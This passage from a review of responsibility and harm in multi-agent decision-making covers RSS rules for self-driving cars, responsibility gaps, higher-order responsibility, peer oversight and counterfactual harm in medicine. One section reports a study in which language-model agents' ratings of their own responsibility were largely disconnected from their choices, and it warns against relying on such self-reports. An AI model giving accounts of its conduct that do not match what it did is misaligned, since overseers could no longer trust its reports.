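Mobileye replies that a robot reacts faster than a person and can often brake better, so regulators can allow it shorter gaps. In *Vision Zero* (2019), the company also proposes adding RSS braking to cars with human drivers, and claims that this need not reduce the flow of traffic. It criticises emergency braking systems that consider only current speeds. Such a system may detect no danger when a car follows 3 cm behind another at 36 km/h, if their speeds are almost equal. With the parameters used above, RSS would require a gap of nearly 16 m. The example shows that the older systems miss a real danger, but it does not show that traffic would flow as well with the longer gap.

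### Crashes that the car could have avoided

A car that only had to avoid fault might let a reckless driver hit it when it could easily have moved. The fifth rule is meant to prevent this. If another car fails to respond properly, the self-driving car must make a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger, provided one exists that stays within limits on acceleration and does not break the rules with respect to anyone else. According to Mobileye, the car may cross lane markings to do this. A car that fails to make such a manoeuvre has not responded properly, so it shares responsibility for the crash.

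The fifth rule only partly answers the objection. Suppose a car can avoid a fatal collision with an oncoming driver only by scraping the car beside it. An agent that maximised expected utility would swerve, but the fifth rule does not require the car to do so, because swerving would cause another crash. The car would be responsible for the scrape if it swerved, but not for the death if it stayed in its lane.

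The rule also applies only once a situation is dangerous. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car needs about 22 m to stop and will hit the pedestrian at roughly 10 m/s. At 10 m/s, it would have stopped in about 11 m. The car travelling at 15 m/s is therefore responsible by the test of passive responsibility that Parker and colleagues use, because driving more slowly would have prevented the collision.

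RSS excuses the car because a driver who guarded against every such possibility could hardly drive at all. Koopman and colleagues make a similar point about parked cars. If drivers had to assume that each one hid a child about to run out, traffic would stop. They propose adjusting the car's caution to the circumstances. A ball rolling into the street makes a child much more likely, so the car should slow to a crawl, but it can drive faster in the middle of the night, when a child is less likely to be there. The car would follow strict rules within each set of circumstances but use probabilities to decide which set applies. This compromise is sensible, but it gives up some of the certainty that made RSS attractive.

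### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response times and braking rates. These values would determine who is responsible for some crashes, as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a regulator sets B at 6 m/s², and a car follows at 65 m, just over the required 64 m. A child runs out, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve, so in the worst case it hits the front car. Under RSS, the front driver is responsible for braking harder than the rules allow. If B had been 8 m/s², the rear driver would have been responsible for following too closely.

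One set of values cannot suit every road either. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice following one whose braking has no assumed limit. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own values and proof. A car could then keep short gaps on dry roads, but it would have to recognise ice before reaching it.

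*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, says that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". On this view, different countries could reasonably choose different values. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from how the surrounding vehicles have been driving, which makes it less cautious than fixed values would. That may improve predictions, but it is a risky way to set B, because the proof needs the hardest braking that might occur, and the past driving of someone who has had no reason to brake hard reveals little about how hard they could brake.

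### Learning from drivers how they share the work

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses real driving data to learn how road users divide the job of avoiding each other. The method starts from a control barrier function, a safety score with a limit on how fast it may fall, so that it never drops below zero. When two cars meet, their combined actions must respect this limit, and a responsibility share sets how much each car must do to meet it. A car that assumed the worst about the other would have to meet the limit on its own, and would drive too cautiously. Cosner and colleagues use the learned shares both to control a car and to analyse unsafe driving afterwards.

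*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) applies a similar idea to two cars that swap lanes. A car's responsibility is higher the more it departs from its preferred motion to accommodate the other. The car that has to brake and let the other overtake has the larger share at first. After overtaking, the other car has to wait to change lanes, so its share rises. The method failed on data in which drivers who started from the same positions behaved differently, and it gave both cars equal shares wherever they were.

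*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) addresses this by predicting a range of possible shares of responsibility, each with a probability. Nobody can label a recording with the true shares, so the program calculates how the cars would move under the shares it predicts and compares that with how they did move. Remy and colleagues report that it predicted drivers' behaviour well on a public set of driving recordings. Accurate predictions support the shares as a description of driving, but they cannot show that the division is fair.

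In this work, responsibility means the effort of accommodating others, as it did for the delivery robots that learned which should give way in a corridor. This can be the opposite of responsibility under RSS. Suppose drivers on a slip road regularly cut in, and the drivers behind them always brake to make room. The learned model assigns most of the responsibility to the drivers who brake, which could help a self-driving car predict what will happen when it joins the road. But if one of those drivers failed to brake in time, an investigator who relied on the model would mainly blame that driver, whereas under RSS the driver who cut in would be responsible.

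## Groups in which no one, or everyone, is responsible

Under RSS, sometimes no driver is clearly responsible for a crash. The same can happen in much simpler situations where several agents contribute to one outcome. In a standard example, adapted from one by Halpern, two factories, A and B, share a lake. Each has one load of waste and decides whether to dump it without knowing what the other will do. In one version a single load kills the fish, and in the other it takes both loads.

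*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses the strict test that cleared the Montana clemency board, under which agents are responsible for an outcome only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use the same test in their work on the logic of blameworthiness.

Suppose both factories dump. If one load is enough to kill the fish, neither factory could have guaranteed their survival, so neither is responsible. This is a responsibility gap. If it takes two loads, either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion of responsibility. They regard it as a fault too, because each factory can blame the other and people who share a duty often leave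 it to someone else.

Under other tests, responsibility gaps arise in different cases. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates one such test, best-effort responsibility, with three people who all vote to kill a cat. No voter could have guaranteed the cat's survival, and no single vote made its death certain. But a vote to spare the cat could only have helped it, so under this test each voter is responsible for choosing a dominated action. The table compares this test with guaranteed prevention and with passive and active responsibility.

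| Test | One load kills, both dump | One load kills, only A dumps | Two loads kill, both dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed prevention | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Passive responsibility | Neither | A | Both |
| Active responsibility | Both | A | Neither |
| Best effort | Both | A | Both |

Guaranteed prevention is hardest to defend in the middle column. Factory A killed the fish by itself, yet it is not responsible, because factory B might have dumped too. Best effort leaves no responsibility gap here, but Mohsen and Naumov think it makes sense only when all the agents act once and at the same time. The best-effort strategies of De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that best effort could extend to longer tasks.

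### What a factory would do under each test

Suppose a factory saves one unit by dumping, values living fish at five units, and thinks the other factory will dump with probability p. If one load is enough to kill the fish, the factory gets 1 by dumping and 5(1 − p) on average by refraining. A factory that maximises expected utility therefore refrains only if p is below 0.8.

Adding a penalty for responsibility under the guaranteed-prevention test would not change this. Neither factory is ever responsible in this version, so the penalty never applies, even to a factory that dumps because it expects the other to dump.

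A factory that anticipates passive responsibility considers everything the other factory might do. If it dumps and the other refrains, it is passively responsible for the dead fish. If it refrains, it can't be passively responsible, because dumping would not have saved them. It therefore refrains even if it is 90% sure that the other will dump. If both factories follow this rule, the fish live. With p at 0.9, refraining is worth 0.5 on average and dumping is worth 1, so the factory loses an average of half a unit by following the rule.

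This depends on what each factory expects the other to do. If both factories have dumped, neither is passively responsible, as the table shows. A factory that was certain the other would dump would therefore have no reason to refrain under this test either.

When it takes two loads to kill the fish, guaranteed prevention does affect the choice. A factory can be responsible only if it dumps, so two factories that avoid this risk will both hold back, although the lake could have absorbed one load.

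### Dividing blame by the power to prevent

Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply their test to groups as well as individuals. They find every smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the members. Let v be 1 for any set of agents that contains such a group and 0 for any other set. If one load kills, only the two factories together could have guaranteed the fish's survival, so each factory's share is

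½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½.

If two loads are needed, each factory could have done it alone, and each share is

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

The division closes the gap, but it assigns a factory the same share in both versions, whether or not the factory could have saved the fish by itself.

The shares also don't depend on what the agents did. If one load is enough to kill the fish and only A dumps, the pair is still the smallest group that could have guaranteed the fish's survival, so B bears half the responsibility even though it dumped nothing. B therefore cannot reduce its share by holding back while A dumps. Mu and Najib's version of the Shapley value, which compares what the agents did with the best they could have done, gives A a degree of responsibility of 1 and B a degree of 0 in this case.

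In the main example of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, four leaders visit a king. North and East carry 1 and 3 grams of poison, and West and South carry 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but four leftover grams of either are fatal. All four put what they have into the king's wine, and the four leftover grams of antidote kill him. South and any one of the others could together have prevented this, and so could the other three. South's share of the responsibility is therefore 1/2 and everyone else's is 1/6. Yazdanpanah and colleagues say that leaders with more poison have a larger share. This is true of South if the antidote counts as poison, but East carries three times as much as North and has the same share.

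### Forward and backward measures

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, separate the power that a group has in general from the power it had on a particular occasion. They represent a situation as a tree of possible moves and define three kinds of responsibility, each of which applies only to the smallest groups that meet the condition:

- Forward responsibility: from the start, the group has a strategy that guarantees the outcome will not occur.
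- Strategic backward responsibility: at some point in what actually happened, the group could have guaranteed this, given what it knew.
- Causal backward responsibility: the group could have avoided the outcome by acting differently, with everyone else's strategies held fixed.

Causal backward responsibility extends passive responsibility to groups. Suppose one load is enough to kill. If factories A and B both dump, the Shapley value assigns each factory half of the responsibility under all three measures. If only A dumps, the causal measure assigns all the responsibility to A, while the other two still assign half to B.

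In one of their examples, three accident victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can save one victim, and the bad outcome is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can guarantee that nobody dies, so each has a forward share of 1/4. Suppose only bystander 1 helps and nothing would have persuaded the others. Any two of them could have saved the remaining victims, so bystanders 2, 3 and 4 each have a causal share of 1/3. If bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example, however, bystander 3 could have saved both victims by helping. The causal shares then sensibly reflect the influence of bystander 3's bad example, with 2/3 for bystander 3 and 1/6 each for bystanders 2 and 4.

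Baier and colleagues also consider a case in which bystanders 1 and 3 help and the other two do not. They conclude that bystander 4 has the whole strategic share because 4 knew that one more helper would be enough, but this conflicts with their definition. When bystander 2 had to decide, one victim already had help, and bystanders 2 and 3 together could have guaranteed help for the other two victims, so they are also a responsible group. The strategic shares are therefore 2/3 for bystander 4 and 1/6 each for bystanders 2 and 3, even though bystander 3 helped. On the causal measure, if nobody else's choice would have changed, bystanders 2 and 4 each have half and bystander 3 has none.

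Their main theorem confirms the correction. Under this theorem, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends badly, and no smaller group does. Bystanders 1, 2 and 3 are forward responsible, so some of them must form a strategically responsible group here, and bystander 4 cannot be the only one.

Baier and colleagues criticise the way Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat knowledge. Suppose one enemy may or may not have poisoned a traveller's water, and a second enemy, who doesn't know whether it is poisoned, empties the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst. Under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, the second enemy is responsible alone if the water was clean but not if it was poisoned, although this enemy acted identically on the same information in both cases. The strategic measure avoids this problem by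 requiring a strategy that works in every situation the group could not tell apart from the actual one. Leaving the canteen full fails this requirement because the water may be poisoned, so only the two enemies together are responsible.

A computer can decide whether a group is responsible, under any of the three measures, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. However, the tree may be very large because it usually grows exponentially with the number of agents.

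### Letting one factory decide first

Changing the order of decisions can also reduce a gap. Suppose one load is enough to kill the fish, A decides first, and B sees what A has done. If A holds back, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, there is still a gap. Choosing in turn therefore removes one of the three ways the fish could die with nobody responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* compares this to traffic rules such as give-way signs and priority to the right, which settle who must decide first.

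The order in which agents choose can affect who is responsible. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour to the opening of a dance competition. If they choose colours at the same time and the colours clash, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, both men can match her, so both are responsible for a clash. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible.

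Having agents choose in sequence cannot remove diffusion that already exists when they choose at the same time, because an agent that can prevent harm whatever the others do can still prevent it if it moves earlier or later. If it takes two loads to kill the fish, both factories are therefore responsible in either order. Choosing in sequence does not always close a gap either. In the clemency case, clemency requires both the board and the governor to agree, and if the first to decide refuses, neither is responsible.

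Even when exactly one agent is responsible under a model, it may be the wrong agent. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit him from behind. Jiang and Naumov model this as a choice by each driver to brake or continue. Only the uncle could have avoided the collision, by continuing, so only he is responsible in their model. Under RSS, the lorry driver would normally be responsible for following too closely. The model gives the opposite result because it starts when the light changes and leaves out the lorry driver's earlier choice of distance.

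### Responsibility for the gap

When A decides first and dumps, A cannot be responsible for the dead fish under the guaranteed-prevention test. But A could have made sure that someone would be, because B would have been responsible if A had held back and the fish had still died. *Higher-Order Responsibility* therefore calls A second-order responsible, which means responsible for the fact that no one is accountable.

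To define this exactly, let γ mean that no harm occurs, and let vᵢ stand for the choice of agent i. The agents act once each, in order from 1 to n, and see all earlier choices. Ordinary, or first-order, responsibility is

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ.

In words, harm occurred, and after the earlier choices that were actually made, agent i had an option that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. The gap is

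G = ¬γ ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ.

Second-order responsibility has the same form, with the gap in place of the harm. Agent i is second-order responsible if the result lies in G and i had an option that would have kept it out of G. If no agent meets this condition either, there is a second-order gap, and responsibility for that gap is third-order.

If three factories decide in the order A, B, C whether to dump a load, and one load is enough to kill the fish, the verdicts on responsibility depend on which factory dumps first.

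| First factory to dump | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | First |
| B, after A holds back | B | Second |
| A | A | Third |

*Higher-Order Responsibility* proves that with n agents, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than n, as long as harm was avoidable. If it was, there is a set of choices that avoids harm. If everyone before the last agent follows it, the last agent can avoid harm by following it too, and is first-order responsible if it causes harm instead. If everyone before the second-to-last agent follows it, that agent can also follow it, which ensures that either no harm occurs or someone is first-order responsible. If it does otherwise, and harm occurs with no one first-order responsible, it is second-order responsible. The same argument works back to the first agent, who is responsible at order n if no one is responsible at a lower order.

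In the clemency case, the theorem means that a board that refuses is second-order responsible, because agreeing would have made the governor responsible. An earlier result by Shi covers more general games but gives a much weaker limit. When twenty agents each choose between two options, Shi's result guarantees a responsible agent only by order 1,048,575, while the new theorem guarantees one by order 20.

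Higher-order responsibility also falls on fewer agents than group responsibility. If A holds back and B and C both dump, the smallest group that could have saved the fish consists of B and C, who can blame each other. Only B is second-order responsible, because the fish were already certain to die by the time C dumped.

A penalty for second-order responsibility would give the first of two factories a reason to refrain from dumping even if it expected the second to dump. The fish would still die in that case, and the only difference would be that the second factory was now responsible. The definition also does not include a measure of how serious second-order responsibility is compared with first-order, so a designer would have to set a penalty for each.

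Checking a system for gaps is difficult when the system is described by a formula instead of a complete list of outcomes. The basic question is whether, for every harmful outcome, there is an agent with an option that prevents harm for every later choice. This question has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", which makes it Π₃-complete. Problems with more layers are widely believed to be harder, and NP problems have only one. Deciding whether all gaps close by order d is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two layers.

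### What it takes to have exactly one responsible agent

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion takes only two layers (it is Π₂-complete). They show that checking for gaps and diffusion together also takes only two, though one would expect it to be as hard as checking for gaps alone.

The reason is that the combination is so restrictive. If the first agent can guarantee that no harm occurs, it is responsible for any harm that does, so without diffusion no later agent can be responsible. That requires later choices to make no difference. Otherwise, some later agent would have the final choice between harm and safety, and would be responsible for choosing harm. If the first agent cannot guarantee safety, the same reasoning applies to the next agent, and so on.

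A system without gaps or diffusion therefore always has one agent whose move settles the outcome, unless harm is already impossible. Earlier choices may affect which agent this is. Naumov and Tao call a similar arrangement an "elected dictatorship". This kind of arrangement is easier to check because a computer only has to test the deciding agent's options against one possible continuation instead of all of them, which removes the third layer.

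This makes the ideal of exactly one responsible agent less attractive. With one such agent, it is clear whom to ask after an accident, but nobody else can correct that agent's mistakes.

### Making several agents responsible on purpose

Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. In their terms, a system has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome under the guaranteed-prevention test. When k is 1, there is no responsibility gap, and when k is 2, another agent can still prevent the harm if one fails or acts maliciously.

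The first example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its load into one of two neighbouring lakes. The fish in a lake die if it receives two loads, and the death of the fish in any lake counts as harm. If the factories act at the same time, none is ever responsible. If they act in turn, a responsibility gap remains. Putting the second and third factories under one company closes this gap, because the company can always send their waste to the two lakes the first factory did not use. The gap remains if the company instead controls the first and second factories.

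In a larger example, six factories act in turn, each lake borders four of them, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. If one AI agent controls all six factories, the result is one-oversight. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can spread its three loads evenly over the lakes so that no lake receives more than three in total. Both are therefore responsible if any fish die.

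Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They prove this by giving each position in the decision process a number, which is 0 if harm is already inevitable and otherwise roughly the number of wrong moves still needed to make it so. No move lowers the number by more than one, and there is always a move that does not lower it.

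Let agent 1 control every position numbered 1, agent 2 every position numbered 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at k or higher, it can reach harm only by passing down through every number from k to 1, each controlled by a different agent. Each agent could have prevented the harm by refusing to lower the number, so all k are responsible. No division of the positions can guarantee more responsible agents than the starting number. In the three-lake example that number is 1, so two-oversight is impossible.

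A computer can find the numbers and the division in polynomial time. This is consistent with the harder results of Jiang and Naumov, because Mohsen and Naumov start from a complete map of the decision process. That map grows quickly, since six choices with two options each lead to 64 outcomes and thirty lead to more than a billion. The method also assigns control by position in the decision process, so different agents might control the same factory depending on what the earlier factories did. This would be awkward for companies, though it may be practical for software.

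Two-oversight also ensures only that a second agent could step in. If both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, and if each relies on the other, both may fail to act. Mohsen and Naumov treat this arrangement as a safeguard, but Jiang and Naumov associate it with bystanders who do nothing.

### Credit and blame between language-model agents

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied whether shared responsibility affects agents' choices. They had 800 language-model agents play a game in 400 pairs and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game in pairs in an earlier study, so no person played with an agent.

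Players chose one of nine places on a line with a predator at the far end. Place 5 was worth 25 points, place 9 was worth 81, and an attack lost the player 10. Attacks were more likely further along the line, but players had to learn the risk from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player had 60 rounds with a partner. The partners chose separately, went to the midpoint of their two choices, and shared the result, with gains and losses doubled for the pair. Each player then privately rated their share of the credit or blame, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

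All the agents ran on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. To make them differ, Okada and colleagues gave each a short description that made it risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking.

Both people and agents moved towards their partners. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, by about 0.54 places compared with 0.34 for the more cautious one. Among agents, the more cautious partner moved further, by 0.67 places compared with 0.36. People also tended to respond to their partner's latest move, but Okada and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the agents.

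Neither partner could rule out an attack alone, because the other's choice could pull the pair towards the predator. Under the guaranteed-prevention test, neither was therefore responsible for any loss, but the players still assigned blame. People and agents both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. People who had made the safer choice accepted 30% of the blame on average after an attack, but claimed 47% of the credit after a success. Agents that had made the safer choice put their share at 43% in both cases.

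Okada and colleagues measured self-serving bias as the average credit a player claimed minus the average blame it accepted. They also used each player's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to its partner's preference, from 0 (ignoring the partner) to 1 (following the partner completely).

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving bias | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| Average weight on the partner | 0.34 | 0.21 |
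| Correlation between bias and weight | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| The same, allowing for the distance between partners | −0.13 | −0.04 |

People who gave more weight to their partners were less self-serving. This link was weaker in the agents, and was no longer statistically significant once Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. They conclude that the agents' attributions were largely separate from their willingness to compromise, and warn against relying on what agents report about their own responsibility.

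The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for a complete separation is weak. Partners who compromise end up closer together, so controlling for distance may remove part of the link being tested. After that adjustment, the difference between people and agents is uncertain (p = 0.063). The agents also chose an equal split in 74% of rounds, so their bias varied little and any correlation with it would be hard to detect.

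The ratings also had no effect on the game. Partners never saw them, and agents lost no points for being blamed, so an agent had no reason to consider blame when choosing a place. An experiment on anticipated responsibility would have to penalize agents for being blamed, or tell them to expect blame, and then measure whether their choices changed.

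## Two treatments with the same survival rate and what utility leaves out

The factories and cars in the earlier examples can lower their responsibility by making a bad outcome less likely. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a choice where this is impossible because the same share of people die either way. Half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate for Treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as for Treatment 2.

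If only survival matters, an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, though they cite no survey of doctors. Their explanation is that nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

In this example, patients have three independent traits. Half would recover if left alone, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Treatment 2 therefore kills 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients even though they would have lived untreated.

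That figure depends on the assumption of independence. If everyone with the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, Treatment 2 would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. If they would all have recovered, the figure would be 20%. A trial can't distinguish these cases, because each patient receives only one treatment and the survival rates are the same in every case.

### Harm compared with a default action

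Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which here is no treatment. If the agent took action a with result y, and the default d would have led to y* for the same person, the harm is

max(0, U(d, y*) − U(a, y)),

where U is that person's utility. The agent averages this over everything it does not know about the person. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

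| Action | Survive | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

The last column is the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, much as Mu and Najib do with responsibility. With any λ above zero, Treatment 1 scores higher than Treatment 2.

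Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply it by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade leaves Alice's existing risk in place. An assistant that penalises harm makes it only if λ, the weight on harm, is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, with a 16% chance of multiplying a loss, so aversion to harm doesn't always prevent large bets.

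### Objectives that see only what happened

A designer may not avoid this problem by adjusting the objective that the agent maximises. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual result. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem concerns a default action and two others, where the best result of each is better for the person than the worst result of either of the others. It states that for every factual objective, the link between actions and results could change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful actions.

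Suppose the designer subtracts extra points for each death after Treatment 2, so the agent chooses Treatment 1. The disease then changes so that the treatments swap roles: Treatment 1 now saves 80% of patients and kills 20%, while Treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the agent sees the same statistics and still chooses Treatment 1, even though 10% of all patients now die from it who would have lived untreated. Retraining the agent on new survival data would not help. An agent that penalised harm directly would switch, but only if its causal model reflected the change, which it couldn't learn from survival rates alone.

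As worded, the theorem has an exception. An objective that rewards only the default action would lead an agent to treat no one, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself.

The abstract's claim that ordinary learning algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after some changes is also too strong for an agent that maximises the patient's own expected utility. Such an agent never passes over an option with more expected utility, so its choice can be strictly harmful only when two options tie exactly, as they do here. In a tie, it may choose the harmful option, but it isn't guaranteed to.

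### A lower dose and a higher death rate

Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a model fitted to earlier trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces a patient's score on a symptom scale. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg, but the best dose with λ = 100 was 17.3 mg. They report that a dose with 2% less effect than the maximum does 90% less harm.

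The model's parameters reproduce these figures, but they also show that there was little harm to remove. At 19.3 mg, the average improvement is about 10.4 points and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. The lower dose therefore reduces the average improvement by 0.2 points and the expected harm by less than 0.005 points. The model includes symptoms but not side effects. It also assumes that the unexplained variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same without the drug, which no trial can check.

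Richens and colleagues consider a fairly large λ appropriate in medicine, because treatments should do much more good than harm. But in their opening example, the same values could lead to many more deaths. If only Treatment 2 is available, treating a patient is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and not treating is worth 0.5. An agent with λ above 3 therefore withholds the treatment, and half the patients die instead of a fifth.

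Suppose Treatment 1 is available again, and a new version of Treatment 2 saves 96% of patients and kills 4%. Half of those it kills would have lived untreated, so with λ = 10 its value is 0.96 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.76. The agent chooses Treatment 1, which is worth 0.8, and five times as many patients die as would with the new version. A patient who only wanted to live would choose the new version. A small λ that matters mainly when the survival rates are close is much easier to defend.

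### The dispute over the default

Any figure for harm also depends on the default action used for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects to using a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default, so by definition the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and need not be what the doctor ought to have done. They say that to judge whether the drug was harmful, one should compare it with no drug.

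Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of well-being below which a result can count as harm. An action harms someone if it causes a result below this level when some alternative would have led to a better one. They test causation by holding some actual facts fixed, as in the test that identified Suzy's rock as the cause of the broken bottle. The default can vary by place. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

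The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) returns to the two treatments and takes being cured as the default. It holds Treatment 2 responsible for every death that follows it, even if the disease would have killed the patient anyway. Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8) who die after it but would have lived with Treatment 2. The same method gives 46% for no treatment, because half the patients would die untreated and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

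| Action | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with a cure |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is less harmful than Treatment 2 by both methods, but the methods give different results for doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They are right, but an agent that also values survival would choose to treat nobody only if λ were above 3.

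Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that a drug that works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial rather than harmful. This seems right for Treatment 1. If its harm were measured against the best available alternative, that harm would fall from 16% to zero when the hospital ran out of Treatment 2, even though Treatment 1 would have the same effect on every patient.

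They also criticise Beckers and colleagues' test of causation. In one of their examples, a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The test can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have worked, so by the test the officer harmed the soldier. But if the officer had tried a rescue, the first sharpshooter would have fired and the soldier would still have died.

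Neither approach removes the need for a moral judgment about the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill a healthy visitor, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Counting lives favours killing him. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while sparing him harms nobody. But the five patients are alive now, so dying also leaves them worse off than the default. Their deaths count as no harm only if the default is that Billy lives and they die. That default may be reasonable, but choosing it decides the answer before any harm is calculated.

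Statisticians disagree about a similar choice in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual. According to Beckers and colleagues, Dawid and Senn defend treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit. If Treatment 2 is the only option, the first rule favors giving it, but the second does so only if the extra weight on harm is small enough. An artificial agent would also have to rely on its own model of cause and effect, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected causal harm relative to an AI's internal model.

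### An option that nobody chooses

If a cure is the default, the harm done by Treatment 1 depends on whether Treatment 2 is available. Regret also depends on the available alternatives, so adding one can change which strategy an agent chooses. Suppose the warehouse robot from the first example gains a side route that is open only when the worker blocks the main one. A new strategy, E, relies on the side route and finishes all ten tasks if the worker blocks and none if he helps.

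| Strategy | Tasks if the worker helps | Tasks if the worker blocks | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 10 | not available | 10 |

A robot that minimises its largest regret chooses B when E is unavailable. It chooses C when E is available, although it never uses E and the results of B and C are unchanged. It switches because E raises the best attainable result with an obstructive worker from five tasks to ten, so B now falls six tasks short in that case instead of one.

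Expected utility can't produce this switch if utility depends only on the tasks done, because a strategy's expected utility then depends only on its own results and their probabilities. With an 80% chance of help, E scores only 2, and the scores of A to D do not change. A new option can't change the order of the old ones, although it may rank above them all. Many theorists regard this stability as part of being rational. For example, a diner who prefers fish to chicken should not change to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has beef.

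The change is less strange for an agent that must answer for its choices. Before E was an option, a supervisor who expected the worker to block could complain that B left one avoidable task undone. Now the supervisor can complain about six such tasks. Similarly, a doctor who uses Treatment 2 has more to explain if Treatment 1 is available.

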